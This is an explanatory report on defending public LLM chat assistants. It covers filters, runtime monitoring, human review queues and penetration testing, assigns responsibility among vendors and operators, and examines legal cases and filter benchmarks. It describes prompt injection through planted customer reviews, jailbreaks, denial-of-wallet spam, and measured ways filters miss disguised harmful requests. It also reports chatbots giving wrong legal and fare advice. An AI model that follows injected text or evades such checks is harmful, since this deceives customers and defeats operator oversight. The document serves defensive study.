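# Human review, monitoring and external penetration testing around a public LLM assistant

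## What a public assistant faces and what each layer does

Many organisations now put a chat assistant on their public website to answer questions about products, orders or services. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast amount of text to write replies in ordinary language. Safety filters automatically check the messages going into the model and the answers coming out, and block some of the harmful ones. Three other layers deal with the rest. Runtime monitoring collects and analyses signals from the live service, human reviewers read conversations that look wrong, and external penetration testers attack the system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

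An assistant consists of a language model, the chat window on the page (the widget), the retrieval that looks up documents for an answer, the tools that fetch an order or book an appointment, and the logs. Up to three companies are involved. The model developer trains the language model, the vendor builds the assistant on that model and sells it, and the operator puts the assistant on its own site and is accountable to the people who use it. Their systems connect in different ways. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 ready-made chatbot products. In the ten general commercial products, each message goes through the vendor's servers to the model developer. In the seven made for WordPress, a common program for building websites, the operator's own site contacts the model developer directly, using an account the operator pays for.

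### An open page and a login

When users must log in, the operator knows who is writing. It can set a limit for each account, ask the account holder what a strange message meant, and shut out anyone who abuses the service. The number of accounts also roughly limits the traffic. On an open page, the operator has at best an internet address and a browser session to identify a visitor, who can replace both in seconds. One script can send more messages in an hour than all the genuine customers combined.

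The text is also unrestricted. The sites that Kaya and colleagues studied use 93 languages, and five of these account for 81% of the sites. The other 88 matter more than their share suggests, because models perform worse and comply with malicious requests more readily in languages with little training data.

The same researchers found 10,417 sites carrying the code of one of these products in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, including sites of local governments, universities and international airports. These counts overstate the number of working assistants. The researchers checked 200 sites by hand and found that 125 had a chatbot that replied.

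A login narrows the problem without removing it. An assistant for staff may still read emails and web pages that strangers wrote.

### Five groups of threats

A public website faces ordinary web attacks whether or not it has an assistant. For example, a scanner may request a configuration file in case an administrator left one in a public folder. These attacks don't involve the language model, and ordinary web defences are the right response. A chatbot is also a website add-on, and Kaya and colleagues point out that add-ons have a long record of ordinary web security flaws.

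Spam bots post in chat windows as they do in other text boxes. A script pasted the same gambling advert into the chat of one customer of the vendor Rapidflare about a thousand times in a month. Such spam isn't meant to manipulate the model, but every reply costs the operator money. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the operator's bill, beside the more familiar attacks that make a service unavailable. Small operators have little spare budget for this. Of the 162 chatbots visible in the hand check by Kaya and colleagues, 13 had stopped replying because the operator's paid quota had run out, though the cause may well have been ordinary use.

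Prompt injection and jailbreaks are the attacks specific to language models. In a prompt injection, text from a user or a retrieved source makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. A mild example is a visitor getting a shoe shop's assistant to write poems about cheese. A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its safety training or filter should block. The two overlap, since an attacker can use an injection to achieve a jailbreak, but the cheese poem is not a jailbreak because it breaks the shop's rules and not the model developer's.

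An injection is indirect when the text sits in a document that the assistant later retrieves, so an innocent visitor may trigger it. Kaya and colleagues took a random sample of 100 online shops that used the most common of the 17 products. Of these, 36 showed customer reviews on their product pages, and 13 had assistants that could repeat details from those reviews. Anyone able to post a review at those 13 shops could therefore put text in front of the model. The researchers planted nothing, so the figure measures exposure rather than how many shops had been attacked. They think it is too low because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some declined to discuss customers.

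A public assistant can give wrong or unauthorised answers without being attacked. For example, a visitor may ask in good faith what a used car costs, and the assistant may name a price that nobody at the dealership approved. A filter would find nothing suspicious in the visitor's question. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit body for software security, describes a similar case in which a user coaxes the price out of the chatbot. It leaves open whether such a price would bind the seller.

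The last group is users who may harm themselves or others. For example, a man asking a pharmacy's assistant about a late delivery might add that he has stopped caring whether it comes, or whether anything does. His message breaks no rule, and a filter that only blocked it would leave him with no reply. Security taxonomies barely cover such users. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen threat categories, including misinformation and misuse, but none for a user in distress.

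### The path of one message

Suppose a visitor asks a shop's assistant whether a certain electric heater is safe to use in a bathroom. The correct answer is no.

Before reaching the assistant, a request first goes through the edge controls, which are ordinary web defences such as a limit on requests per minute or a check for bots. They check the sender's address and the speed and form of the request, so a single question from a normal browser passes.

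The input filter then checks the wording for attacks and forbidden subjects. It finds neither.

Retrieval fetches the product page and, in a shop like those 13, some customer reviews. One reviewer writes that he is delighted with the heater in his bathroom. Model developers train their models to give the operator's instructions more weight than retrieved text, which helps against planted instructions. Seven of the 17 products in the study by Kaya and colleagues undo that protection by labelling retrieved text as operator instructions. Nobody planted anything in this review. The model could still decline to answer or refer the visitor to the manual, but it relies on the review and writes that the heater is fine.

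If the visitor had asked for a refund instead, the model would have called a tool, and a further check could have blocked the call. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang prefer fixed rules outside the model wherever a rule can express the limit, such as a maximum sum per transaction, and they would have a person approve anything irreversible. An operator can have a person approve a few refunds a day, but not every sentence the model writes about heaters.

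The output filter examines the answer before or while the visitor reads it, depending on a setting. Assistants often display a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to filter such a stream on Amazon's cloud service for language models. In synchronous mode, the filter scans each piece before sending it, which delays the reply a little. In asynchronous mode, the pieces go out immediately while the filter scans them in the background, so a visitor may read unsuitable text before the filter cuts off the rest. The choice of mode makes no difference in the heater example, because a polite but mistaken sentence contains nothing that an ordinary content filter looks for.

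The visitor now has the answer. The edge controls, input filter, model and output filter could each have kept it from him, but no later step can.

The logs record the exchange but may not show which sources the model retrieved. Kaya and colleagues report that all but two of the products that feed visitors' text to the model leave these sources out of the logs they show the operator, so staff would see the wrong answer but could not trace it to the review. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang propose that the log identify every retrieved document and include the model version, tool inputs and filter results.

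Runtime monitoring searches these records, and signals from the other layers, for patterns such as a burst of identical questions. Monitoring, a user or a member of staff can flag a conversation or an account, which marks it for someone to examine. One wrong answer about a heater probably won't be flagged unless the visitor complains. If it is flagged, or if the operator draws it in a random sample, the conversation enters the human review queue, an ordered list of conversations that people read and decide on. A reviewer who does not know whether the heater is dangerous escalates the case, passing it to someone with more expertise or authority inside or outside the organisation. The shop can then remove reviews from retrieval and correct the answer for the next visitor, but it cannot warn the visitor who asked because it does not know who he is.

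Penetration testing happens outside this path. Testers periodically attack the live system or a faithful copy of it to find out which of these layers stop them.

| Layer | What it examines | How fast it acts | What it can do | What it cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge controls | Address, origin, speed and form of a request | Before the assistant receives the message | Prevent | What the words mean |
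| Input filter | The user's message, sometimes the earlier conversation | Before the model answers | Prevent | Text that retrieval adds later; a user's real situation |
| Retrieval and model | Operator's instructions, conversation, retrieved text | While it composes the answer | Prevent, by refusing or through limits on tools | Who is asking; whether a source is true |
| Output filter | The answer, whole or in pieces | Before the user reads it, or slightly after in asynchronous mode | Prevent, sometimes only in part | Whether an inoffensive answer is correct |
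| Logs | Whatever the operator chose to record | At once, but only as storage | Supply the evidence for detecting and deciding | Anything nobody set them to record |
| Runtime monitoring | Signals across many conversations | Seconds to hours after the answer | Detect | Patterns that no rule or statistic covers |
| Human review queue | Flagged and sampled conversations in full | Minutes to days after the answer | Decide | Conversations with no flag that the sample missed |
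| Penetration test | Every part of the system within the agreed scope | Over days or weeks, at intervals | Verify | Changes after the test; parts outside the scope |

### Four numbers for judging a check

Four terms describe how well a filter or monitor works, and this example uses invented figures to define them. An assistant receives 200 harmful attempts a day, and its filters block 190. It answers 100,000 conversations a day, including the 10 harmful ones the filters missed.

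Recall is the share of harmful conversations that a check catches. The filters catch 190 out of 200, so their recall is 95%. The base rate is the share of conversations that are harmful. Among answered conversations, it is 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%.

Suppose monitoring examines the 100,000 answered conversations, 10 of which are harmful, and flags 8 harmful and 100 harmless ones. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags, is 100 out of 99,990, or about 0.1%. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is 8 out of 108, or about 7%.

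A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds excellent and a precision of 7% sounds dreadful, yet both describe the same monitor on the same day. The base rate connects them. With *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If 100 of the answered conversations were harmful instead of 10, the monitor would flag 80 of them along with roughly the same 100 harmless ones, and its precision would rise to about 44% even though the monitor had not improved. A supplier's precision figure from a test set in which half the messages are attacks is therefore a poor guide to the monitor's precision on a public website.

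A real operator never sees the 10. It knows what its checks caught and has to estimate the rest, usually by having people read a random sample.

### Penetration tests and red teaming

Suppliers sell outside testing under two names. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, defines a penetration test as a way to gain assurance in a system's security by trying to breach it with an adversary's tools and techniques. The system's owner authorises the test, which has an agreed scope and period. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) write that a penetration test is valuable for the evidence it produces, because testers go beyond listing possible weaknesses and try to establish that an attacker can use one and what damage follows.

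AI red teaming is adversarial testing of what someone can make a model or an assistant say or do. It may or may not include a security test of the system around the model. NIST, the US standards institute, has separate glossary entries for red teaming and penetration testing, and they overlap little. Its longest definition of *penetration testing* involves imitating real attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network. It defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. Reading another customer's orders through a badly protected server is a classic penetration-test finding, while talking the assistant into promising free shipping for life is a red-team finding, which can happen even when every server is secure.

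Penetration testing and AI red teaming each leave gaps when done alone. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that sorts a company's security alarms. An attacker plants text in a document that the assistant later retrieves, which causes it to downgrade a serious alarm. A test that counts only stolen passwords and server break-ins would miss this attack. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose counting as penetration any AI behaviour that an attacker can feasibly cause and that defeats a purpose the system is meant to serve. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red teaming looks for flaws in single models and overlooks the users and the larger system around them. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, propose merging the two fields, so that security teams learn that AI components often contain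 bugs nobody can patch, and AI red teams adopt formal rules of engagement. All three are position papers, and none measures how much more a combined test finds.

Even the wider definition leaves out two of the five threat groups. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a model's error only if an adversary could feasibly cause it. The heater answer and a clumsy reply to the man at the pharmacy both fail that condition. An operator could pass a thorough penetration test with both problems still present, and would have to look for them in its review queue.

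In the market, people no longer use the names strictly with these meanings. OWASP classes "pentesting" separately as conventional security testing, but later on the same page recommends penetration tests whose first layer is prompt injection. In February 2026 OWASP published criteria for choosing an AI red-teaming supplier. The German testing firm usd writes in *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026) that clients in German-speaking countries would call the services described in those criteria pentests. The policy institute CSET objects in *What does AI red-teaming actually mean* that people use "red-teaming" for every sort of AI testing, when it is one phase of a longer process.

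Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers cannot tell whether a supplier will test how the whole system behaves or just run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. OWASP also warns against superficial "jailbreak-only" offerings. The scope of work is a better guide than the name of the service, and it should state whether the testers will attack the website, the interfaces behind it, the retrieval system and the tools, or only type into the chat window.

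## Deciding who is responsible for each layer

In the heater example, staff could not trace the wrong answer to the customer review that led to it. The shop might expect the vendor to investigate, while the vendor might regard advice about heaters as the shop's responsibility. An operator can avoid that misunderstanding by naming, before launch, who prevents each group of threats, who detects them, who decides what to do about a case, and who checks that the arrangement works.

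### A table for one retailer

Suppose a retailer of household goods buys an assistant from a vendor, which runs it on another company's language model. The vendor hosts the chat and stores the logs. The retailer supplies the product pages and the returns policy, and hires an outside tester once a year. The companies could divide the work like this.

| Threat | Who prevents it | Who detects it | Who decides | Who checks |
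| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web attacks | Retailer on its own site; vendor on the widget and chat servers | Whichever company runs the attacked server | Retailer's IT manager, who can take the widget off the site | Outside tester |
| Spam and runaway costs | Vendor, through rate limits and bot checks; retailer, through a spending cap | Vendor, from the traffic; retailer, from the bill | Retailer's IT manager | Outside tester, with an agreed burst of messages |
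| Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Model developer, by training the model; vendor, through filters and limits on tools; retailer, by choosing which texts the assistant may retrieve | Vendor, from the logs; model developer, from abuse across many customers | Vendor's security lead, who tells the retailer the same day | Outside tester |
| Wrong or unauthorised answers | Retailer, by keeping its policies current and approving replies to risky questions; vendor, by loading changes promptly | Retailer's customer service, from complaints and sampled conversations | Retailer's customer service manager | Retailer's staff, with a fixed list of questions after every change |
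| Users who may harm themselves or others | Vendor, by building a suitable reply and a route to a person; retailer, by approving both | Vendor's monitoring; retailer's reviewers | A trained person named by the retailer | Retailer, by rehearsing with invented conversations |

Several companies can share responsibility for prevention, since each controls a different part of the system, but a decision needs one owner. If the assistant starts offering heaters at half price on a Saturday night, someone has to be able to switch it off without first working out whose fault it is. The real version of this table would give names, deputies and telephone numbers.

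The row for wrong answers depends most on the retailer. *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a report for the US research organisation MITRE, collects 52 incidents in which the output of a chatbot or similar program did harm or could have. One of its ten types of risk is a chatbot making a deal its operator never intended. One remedy it describes is to answer certain high-stakes questions with preapproved replies and leave the rest to the language model. The vendor can build this feature, but only the retailer knows which questions need preapproved replies and what those replies should be.

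The division also depends on the product. The WordPress chatbots run on the operator's own account with the model developer, so a retailer using one would take over the spending cap and probably much of the logging.

### What falls between the companies

A model developer serves many vendors and can notice the same attack on hundreds of sites. But it does not know that a particular retailer accepts returns for 30 days, so it has no reason to question an answer that promises 90. The retailer would recognize the error but may never see the conversation, and the vendor, which can see it, may have an outdated copy of the policy.

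Suppose the assistant promises sixty customers in one week that they have 90 days to return a purchase. A month later, one of them brings back a toaster and mentions the chat. The clerk at the returns desk assumes the customer misread it. Nobody learns about the other fifty-nine unless the clerk tells a colleague who can ask the vendor for the transcripts, and the vendor still has them.

Practitioners describe similar problems in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on three online workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025, and on a review of 87 papers. One workshop was for 33 federal staff, one was for 26 outside specialists, and a larger one had 157 attendees. The report puts the total number of outside experts at about 200. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, including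 six categories of monitoring.

Attendees raised the open question of who should do the monitoring several times. They also asked who is responsible for fixing an incident and, if monitoring finds something, "who can act on it?" One asked where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to a traditional security flaw.

Attendees asked what information companies should share up and down the supply chain, and in which circumstances. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that model developers learn how customers use their models only if the deploying company monitors that use, or hears about it from its own customers, and passes the information on. Visibility is also poor in the other direction. One attendee complained that they couldn't see what outside suppliers' applications would do with their organisation's data.

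Better software would not remove all of these obstacles. Logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and a supplier may have promised its business customers confidentiality. Attendees also saw little incentive to report incidents. A vendor that tells one retailer about a successful attack on another gives both a reason to switch vendors.

The report records these questions but doesn't settle them. NIST staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, so the quotations are near-verbatim, and the report rarely gives the number of people who made a given point. It is still decent evidence that specialists had no agreed answer in spring 2025. It doesn't measure how often a harmful conversation goes unnoticed because two companies each expected the other to look.

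### What ETSI's standard assigns

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), a European standard, goes further than NIST by attaching duties to roles. The standards body ETSI adopted it in December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. It defines *Developers* as those who create or adapt an AI model or system, and *System Operators* as those responsible for deploying or maintaining one. The vendor in the table is both, because it adapts a model and deploys the result for other businesses under contract. The retailer is also a System Operator.

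The standard uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. System Operators shall log the actions of the system and its users, but analysing those logs is only a recommendation. An operator could therefore meet the logging requirement without anyone reading the logs. System Operators shall also test the system before deploying it, with support from Developers. The standard recommends using independent security testers but does not require it.

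Several provisions cover information sharing between companies. Developers shall tell System Operators about security threats they cannot resolve, and System Operators shall pass this information on to users. Developers should share their test findings. System Operators shall also tell users how the service will use their data, including any review by employees or partners, so this provision covers a human review queue. A company that works with an outside provider shall carry out due diligence on it.

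The ETSI standard would help the retailer ask the vendor the right questions, but it does not specify which company should store the conversations. Both are System Operators, and both must keep logs. It is also a security standard, so a misquoted returns policy mostly falls outside it. It appears to have no legal backing either, since EVS's catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. A retailer that wants the vendor to follow the standard should write it into the contract.

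### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, distinguishes providers, roughly the companies that develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026.

Few of the Act's duties apply to an ordinary LLM shop assistant. If a system interacts directly with people, Article 50 requires its provider to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Before the Omnibus became law, Tech Jacks Solutions reported that this date would not be postponed, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the later changes to the text as mainly technical. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 were still a draft when Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* covered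 them.

In the example, the vendor would normally be the provider. The retailer could also become one by having an assistant developed and launching it under its own name. ETSI notes that an operator can also become a provider by changing a system.

Article 4 covers AI literacy, meaning staff's understanding of AI, and applies to both providers and deployers. According to A&O Shearman, it has been an obligation of means since the Omnibus, so a company must make an effort but need not guarantee the result. The Act's prohibitions apply to everyone, though a shop's assistant is unlikely to breach them.

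The rules on automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring by the deployer cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone qualifies for public benefits. An assistant that recommends toasters is not high-risk, but it might become so if the retailer also used it to screen job applicants.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus moved the high-risk deadlines to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, calls it misleading to say simply that "the AI Act was delayed", since the amendment withdrew nothing already in force and added two prohibitions.

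So the AI Act does not require this retailer to run a human review queue, now or in 2027. It also does not determine who compensates a customer who relied on a wrong answer. The customer has to claim under ordinary contract, negligence or consumer protection law.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how ordinary law can work here.

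Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the correct rule: Air Canada did not accept applications after the journey. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

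Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a claim often attributed to the airline itself, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The chatbot's link to the correct policy did not help the airline, because customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

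The claim against Air Canada succeeded as negligent misrepresentation. Under that rule, a company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not. An operator with records of regular tests, sampled conversations and timely corrections would have some evidence of reasonable care, though it might still lose.

The decision gives little support for any broader conclusion. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. The airline also relied on its terms of carriage without producing the relevant text, so the tribunal found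 the contractual defence unproven. It did not decide whether better evidence of those terms would have protected the airline.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In March 2024, New York City commissioner Kevin Kim mentioned the Air Canada case while praising the city's own chatbot. "That can't happen to government," he said, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city had launched the chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the company Nuvalence had worked on it with Kim's department.

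Later that month, The Markup and THE CITY published their tests. The chatbot had replied that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. The first two answers were wrong, and the third was wrong except in rare circumstances. The city kept the chatbot online and added a clearer warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. The chatbot then answered yes when The Markup asked whether it was suitable for professional business advice.

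Almost two years later, auditors still found inconsistent answers. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a question about business waste that the chatbot declined to answer the first time and answered in detail the second. The auditors and the city's technology office also disagreed about how to measure the chatbot's quality. The office claimed an accuracy of over 95%. The auditors calculated between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025, using all the questions people had asked as the denominator.

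The office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses, while the auditors put it at 71%. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated the answers only 70 times, 50 of them negatively. Both figures can come from those 50 negative ratings, which are about 2% of the questions and 71% of the ratings. Neither percentage estimates the share of wrong answers, because most users rated nothing and dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating.

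The auditors recommended structured red teaming. The office replied that it already did this and produced a one-page summary of a 2023 test. It believed somebody had checked, but it could not show what the test covered or how often anyone had repeated it. The same problem can arise when filling in the last column of a responsibility table.

The audit also shows that hiring more suppliers helps little if nobody supervises them. The wider MyCity portal, of which the chatbot was a small part, involved about 50 vendors. The city paid one of them $2.5 million under contracts whose deliverables included project plans and a roadmap, but could not show the auditors that it had received them.

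In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", put its cost at around half a million dollars and promised to close it. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A 2025 city law requires a new office to assess agencies' algorithmic tools and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but in July City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it, although the budget included money for six employees.

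### What a contract can move

After these cases, a retailer might decide to make the vendor responsible by contract, which it can do in part. The vendor can agree to run the filters, store the logs, answer alarms at night and repay the retailer for certain losses.

The customer with the toaster has not signed that contract. If the reasoning in *Moffatt* applied, he would claim against the retailer, whose website he used, and the retailer would have to pay him before trying to recover the money from the vendor. The vendor's promise of repayment may also exclude the most likely errors. If the assistant quoted an outdated policy because the retailer forgot to send the new one, the vendor is unlikely to want to pay. Most of the consequences of MyCity could not be passed to a supplier. Two mayors had to answer for the chatbot in public, even though the underlying service was Microsoft's.

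A disclaimer in the retailer's terms with its own customers may reduce its liability in some places, a question *Moffatt* leaves open. Disclaimers are limited in practice because a chatbot's reply can contradict them, as happened with New York's warning.

The contract is more useful for closing the gaps between the companies. It can require the vendor to send the retailer complete transcripts within a day, including the sources the assistant retrieved, to warn the retailer before changing the model or its instructions, and to report attacks seen at other customers without naming those customers. It should let the retailer switch the assistant off without asking the vendor, and settle permission for penetration tests, which may also need the model developer's agreement.

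A small retailer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. It can still hold a test conversation before buying and ask the vendor for its full record. If the record doesn't show which documents the answer came from, the retailer will have to find the causes of wrong answers some other way or choose a different product.

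## Measuring what the filters let through

A retailer whose contract gives it complete transcripts can measure how many harmful messages its filters miss and how many harmless ones they block. It should do this before hiring reviewers or setting alarms, because the reviewers' workload depends on both numbers.

The hypothetical assistant's filters have a measured recall of 95%, so they let through 10 of 200 harmful attempts a day. If the vendor measured that recall on easy messages and the real figure is 60%, the filters let through 80, and monitoring that catches 80% of those sends reviewers 64 harmful cases a day instead of 8. False alarms can change the workload just as much. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1% turns away about 1,000 customers a day instead of about 100, and some of them will call customer service.

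### Three ways to measure

False alarms are easier to count than misses because every wrongly blocked message is among the blocked ones. If the filters block 190 harmful and 100 harmless messages in a day and miss 10 harmful ones, one person can read all 290 blocked messages, but the 10 misses are scattered among 100,000 answered conversations. Someone who read 500 of those conversations at random every day would find a harmful one about once every 20 days.

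A labelled set of messages from the assistant's own traffic is best for measuring false alarms. The operator samples blocked and answered messages, and two people independently mark each one as harmful or harmless under written rules. The set should include harmless messages that sound alarming, such as a customer asking whether a drain cleaner could burn a child's skin.

Measuring what the filters miss requires a second test set, made up of attacks. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) describe how Singapore's government technology agency tested two public-facing chatbots this way. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts, then applied attack templates to them to produce another 33,600. They recommend prompts that target one risk each, reflect local language and vary in difficulty. They also test the whole application from the outside, as a user would, because the operator's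 instructions, the retrieval and the filters all affect the answer.

There were too many answers to read by hand, so the agency used a language model to detect refusals. Goh and colleagues advise checking this kind of automated grading against human labels. They treat a refusal as a practical proxy for a safe answer. This works for most attacks, but it would count a bare refusal to the distressed man at the pharmacy as a success.

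Suppose the filters miss 15 of 300 attack messages, or 5%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 8%, which means 6 to 16 misses a day for the invented assistant. This range applies only if real attackers write like the testers.

Precision depends on the base rate of attacks, so a figure measured on an attack set doesn't carry over to live traffic. Recall may not carry over either. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 for a filter based on text patterns, measured on a small hand-written set. It warns against reading either as a rate for live traffic without a separate representative sample.

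The third method is a record-only trial, in which the filter runs on live traffic and logs what it would have blocked but lets everything through. The operator learns how many real customers the filter would have refused before it refuses any. Since harmful messages also get through, it is safer to run a new filter this way beside an old one that keeps blocking. Messages that only the new filter flags are a good place to look for harmful messages the old one missed, though both may miss the same attacks.

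### Rapidflare's filter benchmark

Rapidflare, the vendor whose customer received the gambling spam, has published figures for both its filter and its firewall rules. Rapidflare is describing its own product, but it gives enough detail to show how such figures can mislead.

Rapidflare's assistants answer technical questions about electronics. Its filter is a language model that reads each message together with the earlier conversation and classifies it as safe, off-topic, a jailbreak, an injection or a message with harmful intent. The company ran 940 queries from the public dataset ToxiGen through the filter, which blocked 926, or 98.5%. The other 14 reached the assistant, which found no relevant product documents and steered the user back to the customer's products. Rapidflare therefore claims it handled 100% of the queries correctly.

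*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups that the language model GPT-3 wrote. Half are toxic and half benign, and almost none contain slurs or swearwords, which makes the toxic ones hard to detect. The dataset tests for toxicity but not for prompt injections or jailbreaks, so Rapidflare's 100% doesn't cover those attacks.

Rapidflare also doesn't say how many of the 940 queries were harmful. *Efficient Toxic Content Detection by Bootstrapping and Distilling Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the dataset's human-annotated test portion contains the same number of statements and that 40% of the annotated data is toxic. If Rapidflare used those statements, which it has not confirmed, about 560 were not toxic, and the filter blocked roughly 550 of them. Blocking them might still be right, since a harmless remark about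 a minority group is off-topic for an electronics assistant. But then the test mostly shows that the filter can distinguish such remarks from questions about electronics.

The test doesn't measure false alarms, since an assistant that refused every message would also have scored 940 out of 940. Rapidflare calls its false positive rate on safe queries "near-zero" but gives neither the number of queries nor the number of errors. It reports zero false alarms on its customers' starter prompts, but those are probably much easier than what visitors type themselves.

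A perfect score in 940 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of 940 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^940, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.3%. For the invented assistant, that rate would mean fewer than one miss a day, but only if its attackers sent messages like those in the test.

The evidence for the later stages is much weaker because only 14 queries reached them. By the same calculation, zero failures in 14 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The three examples Rapidflare gives are also mild, and one reads "Most Muslims are actually very peaceful people". The assistant handled them well because retrieval found nothing relevant, but retrieval would find plenty of relevant material for an attack worded as a product question.

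### How filters perform outside their benchmarks

Filters tend to do worse on messages unlike those in their training and test data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this with 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless messages. He trained classifiers on the internal signals of language models and scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious message above a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.996 when the test messages came from the same datasets as the training messages, but 0.912 when he tested on a whole dataset left out of training. With three other language models, the AUC fell by between 8 and 16.5 points.

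The classifiers may have partly learned to recognise the datasets. If every email in the training data is harmless, a classifier can score well by treating anything that looks like an email as safe. Fomin found that a classifier could tell which dataset a message came from 96.6% of the time. He works for the security vendor Zenity and his paper promotes his own detector, but the drop in AUC counts against that detector too.

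Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten freely available filters on public prompts and on 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts and 33.8% accurate on the new ones, which often presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research.

Young's comparison overstates the fall in accuracy for some filters. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, against only 10 of the 145 new ones, so a filter that rarely blocks anything would score worse on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts. The published accuracies imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and about a third of the harmful new ones, so its performance did fall. The larger version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of the harmful public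 prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, which shows no clear fall. These figures are estimates, because the paper's breakdown of prompts by source adds up to 100 more than its stated total. Young also wrote the new prompts himself, which may have favoured attacks he expected to work.

Filters also miss harmful prompts on specialised subjects. *ExpGuard* (2026) compared filters on financial, medical and legal prompts at a fixed false positive rate of 1%. Llama Guard 3 caught 35.5% of the harmful prompts overall and only 21.4% of the harmful medical ones. Fixing the false positive rate makes the comparison fair, since any filter can raise its recall by blocking more.

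Llama Guard appears in all three evaluations, though Fomin doesn't give the version in his results.

| Test messages | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct harmful requests | 97.4% | 3.0% | Fomin |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 3.0% | Fomin |
| Indirect injections | 27.4% | 3.0% | Fomin |
| Mixed harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks | 21.8% | 2.7% | Young |
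| Financial, medical and legal prompts | 35.5% | 1% (fixed) | *ExpGuard* |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the first row. An operator worried about planted customer reviews needs the third.

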